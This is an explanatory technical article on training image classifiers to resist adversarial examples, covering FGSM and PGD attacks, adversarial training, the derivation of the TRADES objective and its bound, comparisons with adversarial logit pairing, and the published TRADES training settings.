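# TRADES and Adversarial Weight Perturbation: Clean Accuracy, Robust Accuracy and Training Cost

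## Adversarial examples, and how robust classifiers are trained and scored

TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) are two methods of training image classifiers to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. Both refine adversarial training, an older method that trains the network on attacked images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, which adds to the ordinary training loss a penalty for predictions that change under attack. The penalty's coefficient controls how much ordinary accuracy the model gives up for robustness. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduced AWP, because a network can learn to resist attacks on its training images and still fail against attacks on new ones. AWP narrows that gap by perturbing the network's weights as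 well as the images during training. The two methods can be used together.

### Adversarial examples and the pixel limit

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and image they tested, they found a nearly identical image that the network misclassified. In the best-known case, reproduced in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change no viewer would notice.

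A perturbation is usually kept small by limiting the change to each colour value separately. Digital images store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Under the usual limit, ε = 8/255 (on a scale that maps 255 to 1), an attacker can change each value by up to 8. If a pixel has red at 200, green at 120 and blue at 3, the attacker can set red anywhere from 192 to 208, green from 112 to 128, and blue from 0 to 11, because no value can fall below zero. The attacker can change every pixel at once within this limit, but changing one pixel less does not allow a larger change to another. The size of the largest change to any value is called the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm, so this is an ℓ∞ limit. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 0.031, or about 7.9/255, which is practically the same.

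Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such slight changes matter. The model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds the results. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so at ε = 8/255 the shift is about 96m. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Random noise does far less damage because its effects on the output mostly cancel. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen this difference on handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard to read but still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation near 0.06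 left none correctly classified.

The ε limit is one part of a threat model, the statement of what a defence is supposed to withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For TRADES and AWP, the attacker's goal is normally to cause any wrong label, and the attacker can change the image only within the ℓ∞ limit. The standard assumption about knowledge is white-box, meaning that the attacker has the network's architecture and all its weights. A black-box attacker has less, and may only be able to submit images and read the labels. Hiding the weights is weak protection, since Szegedy and colleagues found that images crafted against one network often fool another, even one with a different training set.

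### Loss and the two accuracies

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, z₁, z₂ and so on. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is about 0.11 when that probability is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 10%. The gradient of the loss L with respect to the weights w points in the direction in which L rises fastest. To lower the loss, each training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, w ← w − η∇L, where η is the learning rate.

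Clean accuracy, also called natural or standard accuracy, is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack has altered them within a stated limit. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy if the attacker is allowed to leave an image unchanged.

Ideally, robust accuracy would count only the images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Carlini and colleagues point out that computing this exactly is usually intractable, so researchers run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A weak attack misses errors that a stronger one would find, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

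### FGSM and PGD

An attack uses the same machinery as training, with the roles swapped: it holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the cheapest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image and y its correct label. FGSM uses the gradient to find whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, then moves every value by the full ε in that direction. This is the best possible attack on a linear classifier, but a deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step can miss the best attack.

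Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(w, x^t, y))\big)$$

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted one. For an ℓ∞ limit, this is clipping. Suppose the green value of 120 starts at a random point in its range, say 123, with α = 2/255, and the gradient is positive at each step. The value rises to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection reduces to 128. It stays there unless changes in other pixels reverse the gradient's sign. PGD-k means k such steps.

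The number of attack steps visibly affects measured accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked one robustly trained network with perturbations limited to 8/255 and measured 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Accuracy was 64.2% when they transferred PGD-7 images crafted on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when the source was an ordinarily trained copy, just below the 87.3% measured on clean images. Because all of these are "robust accuracies" of the same model, such a figure means very little unless the attack is named.

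Mądry and colleagues also tested whether PGD gets close to the worst image within the limit. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images from each dataset. The runs ended at many different places, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This is reasonable evidence that PGD is a good attack to train against, but weaker evidence that a classifier that resists PGD will resist every other attack. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, has since become the common test.

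### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into training, but the optimiser that produced them was slow, and FGSM made the idea practical. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images. On handwritten digits, the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Mądry and colleagues then wrote down the goal directly. In place of the average loss on the training images, the network should minimise the average of the worst losses an attacker could cause:

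$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(w, x_i', y_i)$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on each image separately. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, with one set of weights that has to serve all the images. Standard adversarial training, or PGD-AT, alternates between the two:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image.
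3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, with the original labels, and take one gradient step on the weights.

Each weight update makes the attacked images out of date, so PGD-AT has to generate new ones for every batch. It therefore takes several times as much compute as ordinary training.

Step 3 uses the gradient at the old worst image, even though changing the weights also changes which perturbed image is the worst. Danskin's theorem shows that this gradient is still the right one if the loss is smooth and the attack has found a true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experimental evidence that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training.

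They also found that FGSM was a reasonable substitute for PGD in step 2 only at smaller limits, where the two attacks find similar images. At larger limits the network overfitted to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces, did badly on clean images, and had no resistance to PGD.

### What it costs in clean accuracy

Zhang and colleagues trained the same large network both ways on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Clean accuracy was 95.29% with ordinary training and 85.49% with PGD-AT. On the 10,000 unaltered test images, the PGD-AT network made 980 more mistakes, and its error rate was about three times as high.

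The usual explanation is that PGD-AT needs a more complicated decision boundary, the surface in image space where the predicted class changes. Ordinary training only has to put each image on the correct side of the boundary, while PGD-AT has to put a box of images there, extending ε in every direction. A simple boundary that separates two images of different classes may cut through their boxes, and one that bends around the boxes is harder to learn and may fit new images less well. Network size matters for the same reason. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could collapse into predicting a single class for every image, although the same networks learned well from clean images.

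Adversarial training barely lowers clean accuracy on an easier task such as recognizing handwritten digits, where Zhang and colleagues report 99.50% with ordinary training and 99.36% with PGD-AT. Sources disagree about how much of the loss on harder images is avoidable. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the trade-off as inherent. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) attribute part of it to how training handles images near the decision boundary. They still use PGD-AT and TRADES as benchmarks.

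Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy but substantially improves robustness. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker can often reduce an undefended network's accuracy to the level of random guessing. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a PGD-AT network with 87.30% clean accuracy kept 47.04% under PGD-20.

### Datasets and networks

Most of the evidence on TRADES and AWP comes from small images, because attacking every training image at every pass takes a lot of computation. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each hold 60,000 colour photographs, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. CIFAR-10 sorts them into ten broad classes such as airplane, cat and truck, while CIFAR-100 uses a hundred finer classes with only 500 training images each. Tiny ImageNet has larger pictures and 200 classes, also with 500 training images each, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*.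 ImageNet has far more images and classes, and its photographs are much larger. They vary in size, and networks usually take crops of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Dataset | Training images | Images for testing | Classes | Resolution | Colour values per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 32×32 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 32×32 | 3,072 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 64×64 | 12,288 |
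| ImageNet | about 1.28 million | 50,000 | 1,000 | usually 224×224 | 150,528 |

With 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about half a percentage point from the choice of test images alone. A difference of a few tenths of a point between two methods may therefore be due to chance.

Experiments in this area often use two families of network. ResNet-18 is a residual network with 18 layers, in which shortcut connections carry each block's input past the block and add it to the output. This makes deep networks easier to train. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and is used for experiments that need less compute, often in a variant called PreAct ResNet-18 that reorders the operations inside each block. A wide residual network, WRN-d-w, has depth d and w times the usual number of filters in its layers. WRN-34-10, which has about 46 million weights, produced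 the 95.29% and 85.49% above, and WRN-28-10 is slightly shallower. Larger networks tend to have higher clean and robust accuracy, so a comparison between methods is only fair on the same network.

### What these defences do not promise

Robust accuracy at 8/255 measures resistance only to small changes in pixel values. In their lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) mention slight rotations and shifts of the image as natural changes that such a limit leaves out. NIST describes attacks with stickers on road signs and with printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition. It also cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without computing any gradients.

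Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded threat model is "highly limited", but defend it because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. A model that withstands tiny pixel changes may still fail against those attacks, so a good score is better read as a minimum requirement than as evidence of security in use.

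The score is not backed by a proof either. As Mądry and colleagues note, a small worst-case loss would guarantee that no attack within the limit succeeds, but finding that loss requires solving the inner maximisation exactly, and PGD only approximates it. Other methods do give proofs. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, which yields a certified radius, typically for a limit on the overall (ℓ2) size of the change. Formal verification checks the network mathematically, but it has not scaled well because it needs so much computation. The evidence for adversarial training is its track record. NIST lists it with randomized smoothing and formal verification as the three main classes of defence that have proved resilient, while stronger attacks have broken many others.

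## How the TRADES objective is derived

The PGD-AT loss has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues wanted an objective with one term for mistakes on clean images, another for mistakes that appear only under attack, and a coefficient to balance them. They derived one for binary classification and proved that it bounds the robust error. Turning that bound into the loss used in training takes several more steps, which the proof does not cover.

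With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1, and the network needs only one output, a score f(x), whose sign is the predicted label. The product y·f(x) is the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right. The decision boundary is the set of images whose score is zero.

### Natural error plus boundary error

Natural error is 1 minus clean accuracy, and robust error is 1 minus robust accuracy under the strongest possible attack. Boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues start from an exact identity:

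$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

This holds because every image that counts towards the robust error belongs to exactly one of the natural error and the boundary error. If the network misclassifies the unmodified image, the image belongs to the natural error. If the network classifies it correctly, some permitted change must flip the prediction, so the boundary is within reach and the image belongs to the boundary error. Conversely, every image in either group counts towards the robust error, because the attacker can leave a misclassified image unchanged and can push a correctly classified one across the boundary.

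The same argument works for any number of classes if boundary error means the share of correctly classified images whose predicted class changes somewhere within the limit. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) uses this version.

The PGD-AT network with 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% accuracy under PGD-20 has a natural error of 12.70% and a robust error of 52.96%. The boundary error is the difference, 40.26%, or slightly more if PGD missed some successful attacks. About three quarters of this network's errors under attack are on images it classifies correctly without the attack.

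### An example where the two errors conflict

Zhang and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional problem in which lowering one error raises the other. The input x is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Its label is −1 from 0 to ε, +1 from ε to 2ε, −1 from 2ε to 3ε, and so on. With ε = 0.1, there are ten intervals with alternating labels.

The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible natural error, labels every strip correctly and so makes no mistakes on clean inputs. But each strip is ε wide, so an attacker can always reach a neighbouring one. For instance, the point 0.17 is positive, and the attacker can move it to 0.21, where the classifier predicts −1. A classifier that always predicts +1 is wrong on half the points, but no attack can change its prediction.

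| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always +1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

In this problem, the attacker moves x to a point where the other label is correct. A change of 8/255 does not turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog, so the example shows that clean and robust accuracy can conflict, but not that they must conflict on photographs. Researchers still dispute whether they must.

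### Surrogate losses and calibration

Neither error can be used directly as a training loss. Both are defined using the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. This loss is flat except for a jump where the margin is zero, so its gradient can't be used to update the weights. Minimising it is also NP-hard in general, even without an attacker. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss φ, a function of the margin with a useful slope, such as the hinge loss φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0).

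A surrogate only helps if making it small also makes mistakes rare. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when this is so. Suppose that an input x has label +1 with probability η, and that the network gives it the score α. The expected surrogate loss at x is then

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\varphi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\varphi(-\alpha)$$

Let H(η) be the lowest expected loss over all scores, and let H⁻(η) be the lowest over scores that do not favour the more likely label, meaning those that are zero or have the wrong sign. The loss is classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) is greater than H(η) for every η except 1/2, so that failing to favour the more likely label always raises the expected loss above its minimum. With hinge loss and η = 0.7, the best score is 1, which gives an expected loss of 0.6. The best score that is not positive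 is 0, which gives an expected loss of 1, or 0.4 higher.

A convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and slopes downward there. Bartlett and colleagues give an example of a convex, always decreasing loss that fails this condition because it has a kink at zero: e^(−2α) for α ≤ 0 and e^(−α) for α > 0. If 40% of the labels at x are positive, the score that minimises this loss is exactly zero, which does not identify the more likely label.

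The ψ-transform turns the extra cost into a bound on mistakes. Let θ be the more likely label's lead in probability, so that η = (1 + θ)/2. Then ψ(θ) is H⁻(η) − H(η), or the largest convex function below that difference if the difference is not itself convex. Bartlett and colleagues proved that

$$\psi\big(R_{\text{nat}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}}\big) \le R_\varphi(f) - R^*_\varphi$$

where R_φ(f) is the average surrogate loss and an asterisk marks the lowest value that any classifier can reach. For a calibrated loss, ψ has an inverse. The natural error is then at most ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ) above its minimum.

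How informative this is depends on the loss. The last column below gives the value of ψ⁻¹ when the average surrogate loss is 0.01 above its minimum.

| Loss | φ(α) | ψ(θ) | Largest possible excess natural error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(1 − α, 0) | θ | 1.0 point |
| Sigmoid | 1 − tanh(α) | θ | 1.0 point |
| Exponential | e^(−α) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 14.1 points |
| Logistic | log₂(1 + e^(−α)) | ½(1 − θ)log₂(1 − θ) + ½(1 + θ)log₂(1 + θ) | 11.8 points |

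Logistic loss is the two-class form of cross-entropy, so the weaker guarantee is the one that matters for neural networks.

### Theorem 3.1 and its proof

Zhang and colleagues combined this result with the error decomposition. Their Theorem 3.1 applies to any calibrated, non-negative loss with φ(0) ≥ 1, any score function, any distribution of images and labels, and any λ > 0:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\varphi(f) - R^*_\varphi\big) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \varphi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)$$

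The proof has five steps:

1. Subtract R*_nat from both sides of the decomposition, which gives R_rob − R*_nat = (R_nat − R*_nat) + R_bdy.
2. Replace the bracket with ψ⁻¹(R_φ − R*_φ), which is at least as large by the inequality of Bartlett and colleagues.
3. Write R_bdy as the probability that an image lies within ε of the boundary and that the network classifies it correctly. Drop the condition "classifies it correctly". The probability can only rise.
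4. Note that an image lies within ε of the boundary when some permitted x′ has a score of the opposite sign, which makes f(x)f(x′)/λ negative. Dividing by a positive λ does not change the sign.
5. Replace the count of such images with the average of φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) at the worst x′. Since φ lies above the 0–1 loss, the value can only rise again.

Step 5 requires φ to be at least 1 for every negative argument, which is true of all four losses in the table. Cross-entropy with natural logarithms is 0.69 at zero, so it has to be multiplied by 1.44 first. Bartlett and colleagues showed that every calibrated loss has such a factor.

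Because of step 3, the bound counts misclassified images near the boundary twice, once in the natural error and once in the penalty. During training, the penalty also rewards the network for keeping its wrong predictions on these images stable. This is not necessarily a drawback. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) found that adding a penalty of this kind to PGD-AT improved robustness more on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones, and their method, MART, gives the penalty more weight on misclassified images. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) derives a similar bound, which also exceeds the robust error partly because of misclassified points near the boundary.

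The derivation can keep the condition. With two classes, a correct prediction means the correct label has a probability above 1/2, so the 0-or-1 condition is never more than twice that probability. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* uses this bound to turn the condition into a weight, which is small for badly misclassified images.

The left-hand side is the robust error minus the lowest possible natural error, not minus the lowest possible robust error. In the example with the strips, the lowest natural error is 0 and the lowest robust error is 1/2, so the left-hand side, and therefore the bound, cannot fall below 1/2 however well training goes.

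### What "tight" means

Zhang and colleagues describe their bound as the tightest possible one that holds for all distributions and classifiers. They support this with Theorem 3.2, which adds the assumption that φ(α) approaches 0 as α grows. Under that assumption, for any θ between 0 and 1, there are a distribution, a score function and a λ that make the left-hand side of Theorem 3.1 equal to θ and bring the two sides as close together as desired.

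The proof builds such a case from two points, following a construction by Bartlett and colleagues. Positive labels are at least as likely as negative ones at both points, but the score is negative everywhere. Suppose that the positive label has probability 0.7 at both points, the score is −0.001, and φ is hinge loss. The classifier always predicts −1 and is wrong 70% of the time, while the best classifier is wrong 30% of the time, so the left-hand side is 0.4. The average surrogate loss is 1.0004 and its minimum is 0.6, which contributes 0.4004 to the right-hand side. The product of any two scores is 0.000001, and dividing it by λ = 0.0000001 gives 10, which has zero hinge loss. The right-hand side is therefore 0.4004, only 0.0004 more than the left-hand side.

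This classifier has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero, and a small λ makes the penalty vanish. The construction therefore proves that nobody can improve the ψ⁻¹ term without further assumptions. It does not show how well the penalty estimates a nonzero boundary error, and it is not direct evidence about image data. A bound that is exact in one artificial case can be loose in others, which is why *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization* (2023) could derive two bounds for binary problems that are tighter than the TRADES bound.

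Zhang and colleagues also measured the gap on real images. They trained a small convolutional network to tell handwritten 1s from 3s, with ε = 0.1 and hinge loss, for which ψ⁻¹ is the identity. An ordinarily trained network reached zero error and zero loss on the test images, so they took the minimum of each to be zero. They estimated the worst x′ with a 20-step PGD attack. Each upper bound below is the sum of the robust error and the gap they reported.

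| λ | Robust error | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0057 | 0.0124 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0059 | 0.0118 | 0.0059 |
| 4 | 0.0063 | 0.0131 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.0125 | 0.0059 |

They concluded from these gaps that the bound is tight. The gaps are small in absolute terms, but so are the errors, and the bound is about twice the true value in every row. The average surrogate loss is below 0.0007 throughout, so nearly all of the bound comes from the penalty. These results are weak evidence that the bound is tight on CIFAR-10, where twice the robust error of the PGD-AT network above would exceed 100%.

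### From the theorem to the training loss

Zhang and colleagues first drop ψ⁻¹ and the constants, which leaves an objective that a network can minimise:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\varphi\big(y f(x)\big) + \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \varphi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

The TRADES objective omits ψ⁻¹ for simplicity and relies on λ to compensate approximately. With hinge loss, ψ⁻¹ is the identity, so no compensation is needed. With logistic loss, ψ⁻¹ is very steep near zero: reducing the excess loss from 0.01 to 0.001 only reduces the largest possible excess error from 11.8 to 3.7 percentage points. The importance of the clean loss in the bound therefore changes during training, which a constant λ cannot reproduce.

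In the strips example, λ determines which classifier has the lower objective. The values here use hinge loss, with each classifier's scores scaled to minimise the objective. At λ = 1, the objective is 1.00 for the classifier that always answers +1 and 1.75 for the one that follows the strips, so it favours robustness. At λ = 5, the values are 1.62 and 1.20, so it favours the classifier that follows the strips.

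In Theorem 3.1, λ is inside the loss, where it rescales the product of the two scores. The multi-class objective instead multiplies the whole penalty by 1/λ, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues write as β in the documentation for the TRADES code. The theorem holds for every positive λ because rescaling the product never changes its sign. The two-class bound also remains valid when the penalty is multiplied by a β of 1 or more. If β is below 1, the penalty for a flipped prediction can fall below 1, and the sum may no longer bound the robust error.

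Moving to many classes replaces the single score with a vector of probabilities, so the product f(x)f(x′) no longer makes sense. Zhang and colleagues substitute a loss that compares the two probability vectors and is calibrated for many classes, and they name cross-entropy as an example. The usual TRADES penalty is the closely related Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a clean prediction p and an attacked prediction q, it is

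$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

KL divergence is zero when the clean prediction p and the adversarial prediction q are identical, and it grows as q gives less probability to the classes that p favours. The cross-entropy between p and q equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of p, which measures how uncertain the clean prediction is. Maximising either quantity gives the same x′, because p stays fixed while the attacker changes the image.

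But the entropy matters to the bound. Suppose a network gives two classes 51% and 49% on the clean image, and 49% and 51% on the attacked one. The predicted label has flipped, so step 5 of the proof requires a penalty of at least 1. The cross-entropy is 1.001 bits, and with two classes it is always at least 1 bit when the label flips. The KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats (0.0012 bits). It penalises a large change in the prediction but not an image's closeness to the boundary, so a network that gave every image 50% for each class would have no KL penalty.

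The claim of tightness is also weaker when there are many classes. Wu, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *THAT*, point out that the result is specific to two classes. They argue that on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the many classes with tiny probabilities dominate the KL divergence even though those classes hardly affect the prediction. Each term in the divergence is multiplied by p_k, so a single unlikely class usually adds little. Their argument therefore depends on hundreds of these terms adding up, or on some q_k being far smaller than p_k. This is less of a concern on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

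The result of all these steps is the TRADES objective:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_i)\,\|\,p(x_i')\big)\Big]$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image, and p(x) is the vector of probabilities that the network with weights w gives to x. Two approximations remain. Training uses the best x′ that PGD finds instead of the theorem's true maximum, so it can understate the penalty. The objective also averages over n training images instead of the whole distribution of images. Zhang and colleagues left the analysis of finite samples to future work.

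The theory supports the general form of the objective, which adds a loss that fits the labels on clean images to a penalty that compares each clean prediction with the worst one nearby. It does not require the penalty to use KL divergence, and Zhang and colleagues say that the clean and attacked predictions can swap places in the penalty. It also does not give a value for β, so these choices rest on experiments. The theory does not guarantee anything about the robust error of a ten-class network.

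### How it differs from PGD-AT and adversarial logit pairing

PGD-AT compares the attacked prediction with the label, while the TRADES penalty compares it with the clean prediction. Zhang and colleagues argue that the PGD-AT loss may be a loose bound on robust error and may not capture the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. In its two-class form, the PGD-AT loss is still a valid bound, and a more direct one than TRADES, because the surrogate loss at the worst x′ is at least 1 whenever an attack succeeds. But it has no separate term for clean mistakes, and so no weight to adjust.

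TRADES and PGD-AT differ most on misclassified images. Suppose the network gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 0.2, and permitted changes to the image can move that probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4. The PGD-AT attack lowers it to 0.1, and training then raises it. The TRADES attack maximises the KL divergence from the original prediction, which is 0.092 at 0.4 and only 0.044 at 0.1, so it moves the prediction towards the correct label. The penalty then trains the network to reduce this change, which leaves only the clean loss to correct the mistake. But the penalty needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled images.

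Neither objective comes with a proof that minimising it minimises the robust error. In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022), Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues proved that no convex surrogate loss guarantees this for every distribution when an adversary can alter the inputs. Without an adversary, minimising hinge or logistic loss does minimise the ordinary classification error. According to *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), later work identified which losses do give the guarantee under attack, but not how quickly the robust error falls as the surrogate loss falls.

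Before TRADES appeared in 2019, a method called stability training already penalised changes in the prediction, but it used random noise in place of an attack. Zhang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with the same large network they used for TRADES. It reached 94.64% clean accuracy but only 0.15% accuracy under PGD-20, which suggests that the penalty does little for robustness without the search for the worst x′.

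The method most similar to TRADES is adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed for ImageNet in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They reasoned that adversarial training gives the clean and attacked versions of an image the same label, but doesn't teach the network that the attacked image is more like its own original than like any other image of that class. ALP therefore adds a penalty on the squared difference between the network's raw scores, or logits, for the two versions.

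| Method | Fits the labels on | Penalty | The attacker maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | attacked images | none | the classification loss |
| ALP | clean and attacked images | squared difference between logits | the classification loss |
| TRADES | clean images | β times the KL divergence between probabilities | the KL divergence |

Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is zero, but the squared difference between their logits is not. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also stress that the loss in the penalty should be classification-calibrated, which ALP's squared difference is not. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the KL divergence doesn't meet the conditions of the two-class proof either. The methods differ more clearly in how they choose x′. TRADES trains against the x′ that maximizes its own penalty,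 while ALP applies its penalty to an x′ chosen for another purpose.

Kannan and colleagues reported that ALP raised white-box accuracy on ImageNet to 27.9%, from 3.9% with adversarial training, under targeted attacks of up to ten steps. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, then reduced an ALP network's accuracy to 0.6% under the same threat model. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that ALP may provide some real robustness, especially when combined with adversarial training, but much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed. They also found that the measured accuracy depended heavily on the settings of the PGD attack.

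## Running one TRADES training step

Like PGD-AT, TRADES alternates between attacking a batch of images and updating the weights. Zhang and colleagues give the procedure as Algorithm 1 of their paper. The network starts from random weights or from a pretrained model, and each training step then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of m training images with their labels.
2. Copy each image and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every colour value of the copy, x′.
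3. Hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the KL divergence between the clean and attacked predictions with respect to x′, and move every colour value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project x′ back to within ε of the clean image x.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack has taken K steps.
6. Hold x′ fixed and take one gradient step on the weights, using the combined loss.

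Steps 3 and 4 together are

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi\Big(x' + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}\,\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'))\big)\Big)$$

and step 6, with learning rate η, is

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{m}\,\nabla_w \sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_i)\,\|\,p(x_i')\big)\Big]$$

TRADES requires a small change to the code of an ordinary training loop. In the documentation by Zhang and colleagues, a call to `trades_loss` replaces the call to the cross-entropy function. `trades_loss` runs the attack and returns the combined loss. Its arguments include ε, the step size, the number of attack steps and β, and it can limit the perturbation by its ℓ2 norm instead of its ℓ∞ norm.

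### Why the attack starts from noise

Since KL divergence is never negative and is zero for equal predictions, the clean image is a minimum of the function that the attack is trying to maximise, and the gradient there is zero. The chain rule shows this directly. If p is the clean prediction, q the attacked one, and J the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the colour values, then

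$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = J^{\top}(q-p)$$

At x′ = x the bracket is zero, and the sign of zero gives the attack no direction to move in. In exact arithmetic, x′ would stay at x for all K steps, the penalty would be zero, and TRADES would reduce to ordinary training on clean images without any error message. On real hardware, rounding errors may produce some nonzero signs, but these give the attack little useful direction. PGD-AT does not have this problem because its attack raises the cross-entropy with the label, which has a nonzero gradient at the clean image unless the network is already certain of the label.

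The noise is about a quarter of one of the 255 brightness levels. This is enough because the attack uses the gradient's sign and ignores its size. For a small displacement δ, the divergence is approximately ½δᵀFδ, where F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, and its gradient is Fδ. Multiplying by F amplifies the parts of the noise that affect the prediction most, so even the first step is better than a random one.

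### The published settings

Zhang and colleagues used these settings in their main experiments, which trained WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation limit ε | 0.031 | 0.3 |
| Attack step α | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| Attack steps K | 10 | 40 |
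| Batch size m | 128 | 128 |
| Learning rate η | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Epochs | 100 | 100 |

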